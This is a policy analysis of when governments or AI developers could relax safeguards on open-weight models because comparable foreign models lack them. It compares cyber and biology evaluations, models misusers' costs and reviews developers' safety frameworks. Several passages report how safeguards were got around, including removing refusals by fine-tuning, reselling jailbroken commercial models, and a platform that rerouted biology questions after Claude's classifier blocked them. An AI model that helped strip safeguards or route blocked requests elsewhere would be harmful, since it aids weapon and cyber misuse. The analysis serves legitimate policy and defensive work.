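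*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* argues that the memorandum's warning is out of date. It reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat that model at finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The test is private, so outsiders cannot check the result. If it is right, a general rule that distilled models are worse would be as unreliable as a general benchmark, and officials would need to test each model for the ability in question.

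An official would have to assess each safeguard separately. A foreign model that is good at hacking and poor at biology might justify relief from a cyber safeguard but not from a biological one.

### Which versions to compare

Officials should compare the foreign model with the American model without its safeguard, not with the safeguarded version its developer would release. Suppose an American model scores 70 on a test of dangerous ability without its safeguard and 20 with it, and a foreign model scores 35. The foreign model is more dangerous than the safeguarded American one, but the safeguard still withholds the difference between 35 and 70. If officials used the score of 20, nearly any foreign release would count as foreign availability, and the better a safeguard worked, the easier it would be to justify removing it.

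They also need to know what an attacker could get each model to do by fine-tuning it. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as harmful as its researchers could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles in which it could write and run code.

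OpenAI found that the maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse in biology and cybersecurity than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, including China's DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, gpt-oss might have raised biological ability slightly, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss without such training. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

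OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models is the closest thing so far to a foreign availability case for an open-weight model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could, but tested the others roughly as their developers had released them. Further training would probably have made the Chinese models more dangerous too, so the comparison overstated the risk gpt-oss added. However, OpenAI wanted to release the model and ran the tests itself, and a better-resourced or more inventive attacker could make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI's researchers did.

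Z.AI has since built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to additional post-training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.AI did this in about two months with a developer's expertise and computing power, and few attackers have either. But anyone with GLM-5.2's weights and enough resources could have produced some of GLM-5.3's capabilities, and tests of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed those capabilities.

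CAISI's figures may underestimate what open models can do. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full abilities, but it left every model's built-in refusals in place and did no malicious fine-tuning. UK AISI likewise thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models. In both cases, the error would lead officials to reject foreign availability claims they should accept.

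### How far behind the open models are

Evaluators often state the gap between open and closed models in months. They need a common scale for this because they don't run every model on the same tests. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together. The probability that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ is p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

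CAISI then scales the scores so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model scoring 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). The lag is the time from when the leading closed models reached a given ability to when an open model with the same ability was released.

The formula treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is exceptional at one thing and ordinary at the rest gets a middling score. CAISI reduces this problem by calculating cyber ability separately from overall ability. It found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. This put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and about four months behind on cyber tasks.

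UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, in four levels of difficulty ranging from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks that take more than ten years of experience. The second was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The closed models that GLM-5.2 kept up with on the short tasks were more recent than those it kept up with on the long attack.

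In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry later placed GLM-5.3 on an index compiled by Epoch AI. CAISI published an overall figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in its April 2026 evaluation.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
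| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, short tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, long attack | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Barry estimated a longer gap for a newer model, but the gap has not necessarily widened again, because the two estimates are based on different tests.

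These estimates of how many months open models trail the best closed ones matter mainly for a company that wants to publish something close to its best closed model. If the open model that the American developer in this example wants to release is no better than those already out, the lag is irrelevant to its claim. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when Z.AI released it, so an American developer with an ordinary open model could have cited it as evidence of foreign availability with some confidence.

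A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. An open model that is four months behind before such a jump can suddenly fall much further behind in ability, and UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump.

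### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on cyberattacks

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

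Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own earlier run, so a difference of two or three points may come from the test set-up. An official should not decide a claim on a difference that small.

The milestones are more informative than the average score. Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone, arbitrary code execution, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. An attacker who can run code on a victim's computer can take it over, which is much more serious than crashing a browser. If the safeguard is meant to prevent such takeovers, Kimi K3 was not comparable with those models, however close the overall scores might have been.

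However, the gap is harder to interpret on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while two of the best closed models completed it six and seven times.

An attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts, which are cheap at the prices above, give about 90%. One success in ten attempts is thin evidence, though, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to around 45%. Failed attempts may also set off alarms in a real network, while the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for being noticed. Whether Kimi K3 was comparable for this purpose therefore depends on whether the safeguard is meant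 to protect small companies that would not notice 22 attempts or well-defended companies that would detect the first one.

GLM-5.3 was released a month later and narrowed the gap further. Fasano and colleagues wrote that it could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first seen in Mythos Preview, and that CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). eWeek reported that Z.AI's own scores put the model ahead of American models on one cyber benchmark and behind them on another.

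These results seem to conflict with Barry's estimate, which would put GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. They could both be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but much less often, or on easier targets. A model could also meet the "at least once" standard with a single lucky run out of many. An official would want to know the success rate on the hardest tasks and how much an attacker would pay for each success.

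### Thinner evidence on biology

There is much less public evidence for biology, where the argument for safeguards may be strongest. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers for willingness and detail but not for accuracy, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous on this test.

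High scores on science exams do not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. That person would need help with practical problems, such as working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, and GPQA's multiple-choice biology questions do not measure that. UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

The better measure is uplift, which is how much more people can accomplish with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving some volunteers a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do on a harmless task that requires skills similar to those for a dangerous one. This is slower and more expensive than running an automated benchmark. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for such evaluations. Until researchers run them on the main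 open models, a developer seeking relief from a biological safeguard would find it hard to prove that an open model is of comparable quality, even if it is.

### A mock assessment of GLM-5.2

In a hypothetical case from July 2026, two American developers, A and B, ask an official for relief from a rule that requires open-weight models to withhold help with building software exploits and biological weapons. Both cite GLM-5.2. A's model, tested without its safeguards, is about as good at building exploits as GLM-5.2, while B's model is about as good as Mythos Preview.

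Both claims meet the availability criterion. Z.AI has published GLM-5.2's weights, and CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Because GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests, the official has to decide whether it has an equivalent cyber safeguard. It does not, because the model never refused to build exploits when CAISI left out the malicious purpose, and anyone with the weights can remove its refusals.

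The official also finds sufficient quantity, since copies are unlimited and an organised group could rent the hardware. The American models are about as large as GLM-5.2. If A's or B's model ran on a laptop, the finding would be less secure, because the official might ask whether the safeguard was aimed at people who could not manage a server.

Z.AI's model meets the non-US source criterion because the company is based in Beijing and the weights are already outside American control. Even if Z.AI had trained the model partly on outputs from American models, that would not give the US government a way to stop people using it.

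The evidence on comparable quality is unusually good for a foreign availability case. CAISI, a government laboratory, has already run the foreign model on its own servers, and it reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check its setup. The government has since renamed the laboratory, and its remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating foreign systems and their adoption. It could run similar tests for later claims.

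Based on the available scores, A's claim about exploits succeeds because GLM-5.2 gives an attacker roughly what A's model would. Before accepting it, the official would ask CAISI to fine-tune both models for hacking, to check that A's does not have more hidden ability. B's claim fails because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Both models score above 91% on graduate-level science questions, but that would not help B because the safeguard does not concern scientific knowledge.

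Neither developer gets relief from the biological safeguard. CAISI's results show that GLM-5.2 will answer sensitive questions, but they do not show that its answers are good. The official returns both claims and asks for more evidence, as BIS would.

| Claim based on GLM-5.2 | Available | Quantity | Non-US | Comparable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exploits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to fine-tuning tests | Relief |
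| B, exploits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| A and B, biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Returned for more evidence |

B could file again at the end of August, once Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's weights. B's case would then be much stronger, but the official would still need results for GLM-5.3 and B's model on the same hard tasks, with the same number of attempts, after the same effort to make each one dangerous.

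## What a safeguard requirement prevents when an equivalent model lacks the safeguard

Developer A won relief in the mock assessment because anyone could download a foreign model that was about as good at building exploits. A safeguard on A's model could still have prevented some misuse, because people who turned to the foreign model would have had to find it, get it running and put up with its faults.

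A short calculation shows how much this friction can matter. It is only an illustration, and none of the inputs is a measurement.

### What the safeguard adds to a misuser's costs

Suppose someone wants a working exploit for a crime. Let m be the money and time needed to get it from a domestic open-weight model without a safeguard, and f the amount needed to get it from an equivalent foreign model without one. Let t be the amount needed to remove the safeguard that the government would require domestic developers to add. Without the requirement, the misuser picks the model that requires less and spends min(m, f). With it, using the domestic model requires m + t, so the misuser spends min(m + t, f).

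If misuse costs $500 with the domestic model (m) and $2,000 with the foreign one (f), and removing the safeguard costs $100,000 (t), a safeguard requirement raises the cost of using the domestic model to $100,500. The misuser therefore switches to the foreign model and pays $2,000, which is $1,500 more than without the requirement. The increase would be the same if removing the safeguard cost a million dollars, because it can never exceed f − m, the extra cost of using the foreign model.

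| Case | m | t | f | Cost without the rule | Cost with the rule | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguard | $500 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Weak safeguard | $500 | $300 | $2,000 | $500 | $800 | $300 |
| Foreign model equally cheap | $500 | $100,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| Foreign model hard to run | $500 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $500 | $50,000 | $49,500 |

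If the safeguard is weak, as is usual today, the misuser removes it and doesn't need the foreign model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so t is often just the effort of a download. The security company ThreatDown (2026) counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and Alger (2026) reports that users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime, since people also want unfiltered models for fiction, research or curiosity. But a rule that asked only for ordinary refusal training would fail mainly because misusers can remove the training, whatever foreign developers did. Foreign supply limits what a requirement can prevent only if the safeguard resists tampering.

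Whether an extra $1,500 stops anyone depends on how much misusers are willing to spend. Suppose misuse costs $500 without the requirement and $2,000 with it. Of 100 people who would like to misuse the model, 40 would spend less than $500, 35 would spend between $500 and $2,000, and 25 would spend more than $2,000. Without the requirement 60 of them go ahead, and with it 25 do. The safeguard has stopped 35 people, although all of them could have downloaded the foreign model. The extra $1,500 would not deter a state-backed hacking group.

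The cost of misusing the foreign model also depends on how often it succeeds. If an attempt costs $50 on either model, and the domestic model succeeds six times in ten while the foreign one succeeds once in ten, each success costs about $83 on average with the domestic model and $500 with the foreign one. The British and American testers found roughly this gap in success rates between the best closed models and Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack. A foreign model can therefore look equivalent on a benchmark and still cost misusers much more per success.

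### Adding the lag and the people who do not switch

The equivalent foreign model may not exist yet when a domestic developer releases its own. Suppose that an unprotected domestic model would cause the same amount of harm every month, and that the safeguard is perfect. A foreign equivalent without the safeguard appears after L months, and a share s of the harm then moves to it. Until then the safeguard prevents everything, and afterwards it prevents the remaining share, 1 − s. Over a period of T months, it prevents

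L + (1 − s)(T − L)

months' worth of harm. With a lag of 6 months, a period of 24 months and 90% switching, that is 6 + 0.1 × 18 = 7.8 months' worth, or about a third. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Case | L | T | s | Months' worth of harm prevented | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 24 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 33% |
| Foreign equivalent already out | 0 | 24 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 10% |
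| Lag twice as long | 12 | 24 | 0.9 | 13.2 | 55% |
| Everyone switches | 6 | 24 | 1 | 6 | 25% |
| Half switch | 6 | 24 | 0.5 | 15 | 63% |
| Period twice as long | 6 | 48 | 0.9 | 10.2 | 21% |

The share who switch, s, is the most important input, partly because it is the least certain. Testers' estimates of the lag in 2026 mostly ran from about four to eight months, which would move the result only from 25% to 40%. Raising s from half to all would lower the result from 63% to 25%. For an ordinary open model like A's, which is no better than those already released, the lag is zero and the safeguard prevents 1 − s, so it prevents nothing only if everyone switches.

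The length of the period is a judgment call. A longer period makes the safeguard look less effective as a percentage, even though it prevents more harm in total. A sensible end point would be the date when the capability stops being dangerous, perhaps because companies have patched the flaws the model could exploit. Harm is also unlikely to be spread evenly over the period. In cybersecurity, the first months may be the worst because defenders have not yet used similar models to find their own flaws, and then a six-month delay prevents more harm than the formula implies. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need a year of practice, in which case much of the harm would come after the foreign model had appeared.

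The share s refers to harm, not people, and the two can differ considerably. In the earlier example, 25 of the 60 people (42%) who would have misused the domestic model switched to the foreign one. If each of those 25 did about 13 times as much damage as each of the other 35, they would account for 90% of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards and that highly motivated actors are the concern. A safeguard could therefore stop most misusers without preventing most of the harm.

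A safeguard also prevents less harm if it fails early. If one team removes it after two months and publishes the altered weights, the safeguard has prevented two months' worth of harm out of 24, and a foreign release four months later does not change that amount.

### Which models misusers choose

Misusers do not always choose the most permissive model. Much of the recorded abuse in 2025 and 2026 involved hosted closed models rather than open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, of prompt histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models to write malware and find vulnerabilities. Some appeared to be using hijacked business accounts that someone else was paying for.

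This evidence is biased toward hackers who used coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, because Talos worked from files those tools left behind. A hacker who ran a private model without them would have been less likely to appear. Talos also found that the models' guardrails gave little protection, so most of these hackers had no reason to switch. Their use of closed models therefore does not show what they would have done if the guardrails had worked. In one case where a model did refuse, Talos saw the user switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

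Convenience explains a lot of the preference. Transmit Security, an identity security company, cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. This suggests that criminals start with what they know, though mentions don't measure use. Criminals also buy from other criminals, who mostly rely on ordinary AI companies. ThreatDown found that criminal models built from scratch are "vanishingly rare". Many of the products on sale were jailbroken mainstream models or access resold at a higher price. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Xanthorox, a service advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial ones.

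Running an open model privately looked expensive and disappointing at the start of 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found criminals at all skill levels exploring private hosting, mainly to avoid moderation and account bans. Forum members estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training. A seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". In tests published with one open-source security tool, commercial models reliably produced exploit code for about $0.03 per vulnerability, while the code from locally run models was often broken.

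Those estimates would make f much larger than in the calculation above, but they are probably out of date. Some of the models forum members were installing dated from 2023, and GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out after the Check Point survey. Misusers can also use the developers' hosted versions.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking attacker based in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's hosted service to run an automated hacking campaign in May 2026. The attacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Unit 42 concluded that Western companies' controls had probably pushed the attacker towards "the most permissive model". But a Chinese user might well have chosen DeepSeek anyway, because it is a domestic service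 and needs no proxy.

The attacker gained little from the switch. The automated attacks did not break into any of their targets, while the same person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems through manual attacks. Unit 42 attributed the automated failures to how the targets had configured their software, so the failures do not show that DeepSeek was incapable of such attacks.

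The clearest case of organised switching comes from biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform's developer then wrote software that sent biology questions to more permissive models, and a test run before each release failed if any of those questions reached Claude. The scientists could switch with almost no effort because the developer had found the other models and set up access for all of them.

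Anthropic does not name the other models, which may have been closed, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In another of its cases, a researcher planning bird flu experiments was blocked on the stronger Claude models and spent several weeks using two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. The researcher got lower-quality help by switching, which is the kind of loss that f includes. Both cases come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

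Some criminals go to considerable trouble to use the best model. Anthropic found that one hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys. Another group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. These people could have downloaded a capable open model for free, so they evidently thought a better model was worth the risk.

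State-backed hackers also differ in which models they use. Google found Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian groups using Gemini in late 2025. One Chinese group, UNC795, used it several days a week, although Gemini refused some of its requests. But OODA Loop reports that the Taiwanese research company TeamT5 later found many Chinese state-linked groups relying mainly on open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3. Google can see only the use of its own models. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and its findings include the period after Kimi K3 appeared, when open models had improved.

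Many misusers use more than one model. According to TurnTo23, a Californian news outlet, a 2025 OpenAI threat report described many of the networks that OpenAI had shut down as using ChatGPT alongside Claude or DeepSeek. These networks can easily move a refused task to another model.

90% is a reasonable guess for skilled, motivated misusers who meet a safeguard they can't bypass. It could be much too high for casual misusers, and investigators are poorly placed to find out, because a person who gives up after a refusal leaves little to investigate. Talos found that novices got limited results from AI while experienced hackers built remarkable tools. If that is generally true, the people most likely to give up are the ones who would have done the least damage. Anthropic reached a less reassuring conclusion from its own cases, in which individuals ran campaigns that used to need a skilled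 team, but it chose those cases because they were notable.

### Guns and drug ingredients

Governments have long restricted dangerous goods that people could get elsewhere. Chicago banned most handguns from 1982 to 2010, while shops a short drive outside the city sold them legally. Philip Cook, Jens Ludwig and two colleagues interviewed gang members, gun dealers and thieves there and found that buying a gun illegally was surprisingly difficult. Because the market was small and illegal, buyers struggled to find sellers and to learn what a gun was worth. Illegal guns in the city still cost more than guns in the shops outside it.

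Little of that friction applies to published weights, which people can easily find and compare on public benchmarks. Users still need hardware and skill to run them, but they need less of both as hosted services and ready-made software improve.

Methamphetamine is the better comparison for the lag. In 1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make it. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions fell by half. As producers found other sources, the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions were close to theirs within 18 months. The shutdown prevented a good deal of harm, nearly all of it before producers replaced the lost supply. This resembles the calculation with a high value of s, in which most of the benefit comes from the first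 L months.

### MacCarthy's reply

Many laws stop only some of the people they are aimed at. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses this point against the claim that restrictions on open models are futile. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was answering the journalist Tony Peng, who had argued that a US ban would stop legitimate companies while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. The article compares Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, pirated works and child sexual abuse material anyway, although offenders can still find all three.

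The comparison with laws on child abuse material, guns and copyright is a sound reply to the claim that an evadable rule achieves nothing. It is weaker evidence of how much a safeguard rule would achieve, because the three laws work in different ways. The ban on abuse material would be justified even if it hardly reduced the supply, since each copy wrongs the child in it. Gun laws depend on the difficulty of moving physical objects. Copyright is the closest match, because films and model weights are both files that anyone can copy. Piracy persists, yet most businesses and many households pay, so the law does affect ordinary behaviour. However, a publisher can survive a few determined pirates, whereas one person who misuses a model to make a biological weapon might cause a catastrophe.

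MacCarthy also argues that removable safeguards have some value, because people can strip the protections from closed models too, by distilling or fine-tuning them. That is true, but it takes much more effort. MacCarthy accepts that removing an open model's guardrails can take minutes. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign to distill Claude used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

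MacCarthy's proposal goes further than the requirement in the calculation. He wants the government to review all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic, and ban those that fail. A ban on dangerous foreign models would raise f, which a rule for domestic developers does not change. Suppose the ban made the foreign model four times as expensive to use, at $8,000.

| Policy | Misuser's cheapest route | Cost |
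|---|---|---|
| No rule | Domestic model | $500 |
| Ban on the foreign model only | Domestic model | $500 |
| Domestic safeguard only | Foreign model | $2,000 |
| Both | Foreign model | $8,000 |

In this example, the ban alone has no effect because the misuser can still use a domestic model that lacks the safeguard. The ban and the safeguard together add $7,500, five times as much as the safeguard alone.

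Whether a ban could raise f depends on where misusers get their models. MacCarthy argues that they need a website such as Hugging Face or a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. ThreatDown's research gives him some support, since it repeatedly found criminal AI shops using Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Cloud and OpenRouter. But the Zhuhai attacker dealt directly with DeepSeek, and people could share banned weights privately after a single download. MacCarthy accepts that users and facilities outside US jurisdiction are the real difficulty. He proposes cooperating with China, and thinks the US would have more leverage if foreign developers had to meet US safety rules to sell in the American market.

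### Declining to supply, and setting an example

Some people would want the safeguard even if f equalled m and the safeguard prevented no misuse. They think a developer should not provide dangerous help, even if others do. Export officials apply the same principle when they refuse to license police equipment for abusive governments.

The idea is weaker for published weights in one respect. An official who licenses shock batons knows who will receive them, while a developer who posts a model gives the same file to hospitals and poisoners without knowing who they are. But ignorance of the user is less of an excuse if the developer knows what the model can do. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who told an open-weight Chinese model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. MacCarthy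 does not say whether the instructions would have worked. That matters a great deal for the danger, but less for a developer deciding what it should publish.

Foreign developers might also copy the safeguard, and misusers would then have to pay to remove it from foreign models as well. A foreign safeguard that cost $20,000 to remove would raise f from $2,000 to $22,000, though only for abilities that older foreign models lack.

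Chinese developers have taken some steps of this kind, including Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. There is no good evidence that American safeguards prompted these steps. The developers have their own reasons, because attackers also use Chinese models against Chinese targets. The automated attacks that Unit 42 uncovered were aimed at systems in China.

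### What honest users lose

Safeguards also hinder people with good reasons to ask dangerous questions. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection in the models his team studied, but acknowledged that they also have to serve professional vulnerability researchers. Anthropic found the same problem in biology. One researcher, whose stated goals included painkillers, used Claude to design new molecules from animal venoms, but the same method could have produced paralysing agents. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow all the benefits of such work while blocking all the harm, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities through programmes for vetted users.

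The developer of an open-weight model cannot run such a programme on the published file, which is the same for everyone. It could give approved researchers a separate version with the abilities left in, but it would have to trust them not to leak it.

A security researcher whose work the safeguard blocks can switch to the foreign model, just as a misuser can, so the requirement costs the researcher at most f − m, or $1,500 in the example. If 1,000 researchers each lose that much, the total is $1.5 million, or about $43,000 for each of the 35 misusers the safeguard stopped. That would be worthwhile if the misusers were likely to shut down hospitals, but not if they were mostly vandals. A safeguard that affected only 50 researchers would cost $75,000 in total, or about $2,100 for each misuser stopped.

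The total leaves out the effects of honest users switching to a foreign model. American satellite makers lost customers to European companies that advertised products free of US restrictions, and a foreign developer could advertise a model the same way. Users who choose the developer's hosted service also give the developer their data. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations, some with names and company information, into Claude to produce training data.

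Foreign developers would also gain revenue and experience from the new users, which could help them catch up faster. If the lag fell from six months to three, the safeguard in the earlier example would prevent 5.1 months' worth of harm instead of 7.8. A safeguard broad enough to drive honest users away could shorten the period in which it prevents the most harm.

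## Rules that depend on what other developers release

Governments and companies can plan for other developers releasing unprotected models by adopting an adjustment clause, which lets a developer or regulator relax a safeguard if a comparable model is already available without it. Part 768 does something similar for export controls, and several AI companies include their own versions in the frameworks they publish for managing severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with severe-risk frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

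An adjustment clause is much riskier for an open-weight release than for a hosted model. A company that relaxes the safeguards on a model it hosts can restore them the next day, but it cannot do so once it has published the weights.

### OpenAI's clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical model brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. OpenAI must add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

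OpenAI's adjustment clause applies if another leading developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in the same area of capability, such as biology or cybersecurity, if it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk everywhere and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it.

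Under Part 768, a foreign item must be comparable to the controlled one, but OpenAI's clause requires only that the other system has crossed one of the thresholds. OpenAI could therefore weaken safeguards on a model far beyond High because a foreign model had barely reached High. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

The promise to stay more protective than the other developer is a meaningful constraint if that developer runs a hosted service with reasonable safeguards, but a very weak one if the developer has published its weights. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time, so even a mediocre filter on a hosted model would be more protective.

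Each developer also judges the overall risk separately. Suppose five developers adopt the same clause, and each finds that relaxing its own safeguard would raise the total risk by 4%, which it considers too small to matter. If all five relax their safeguards, the total risk rises by about 20%, even though each developer complied with the clause.

The clause does not specify who decides. For safeguards in general, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. The clause also has no end date, so OpenAI would not have to restore the old requirement if the other developer later added safeguards.

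OpenAI can also take other developers into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether planned safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. A careless competitor could make OpenAI's plans look sufficient in this review, without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact some of it.

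Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it, and OpenAI may change or remove it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

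### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers other developers' models whenever it decides whether the remaining risk from misuse of its own model is acceptable. The framework has no separate adjustment clause. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept weaker protection against theft of the weights if that protection matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

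In this part of the framework, Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards reduce risk to society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones, but it does not promise to stay ahead of its competitors or to announce when their releases influence a decision. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the April 2026 update an improvement overall but criticised the company for relying on its own judgement with limited outside accountability.

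Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company then dropped a pledge to pause development, and quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

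Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still commits unconditionally to certain protections, including classifiers, for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. A foreign developer's release of an equally dangerous model would therefore not entitle Anthropic to remove its classifiers.

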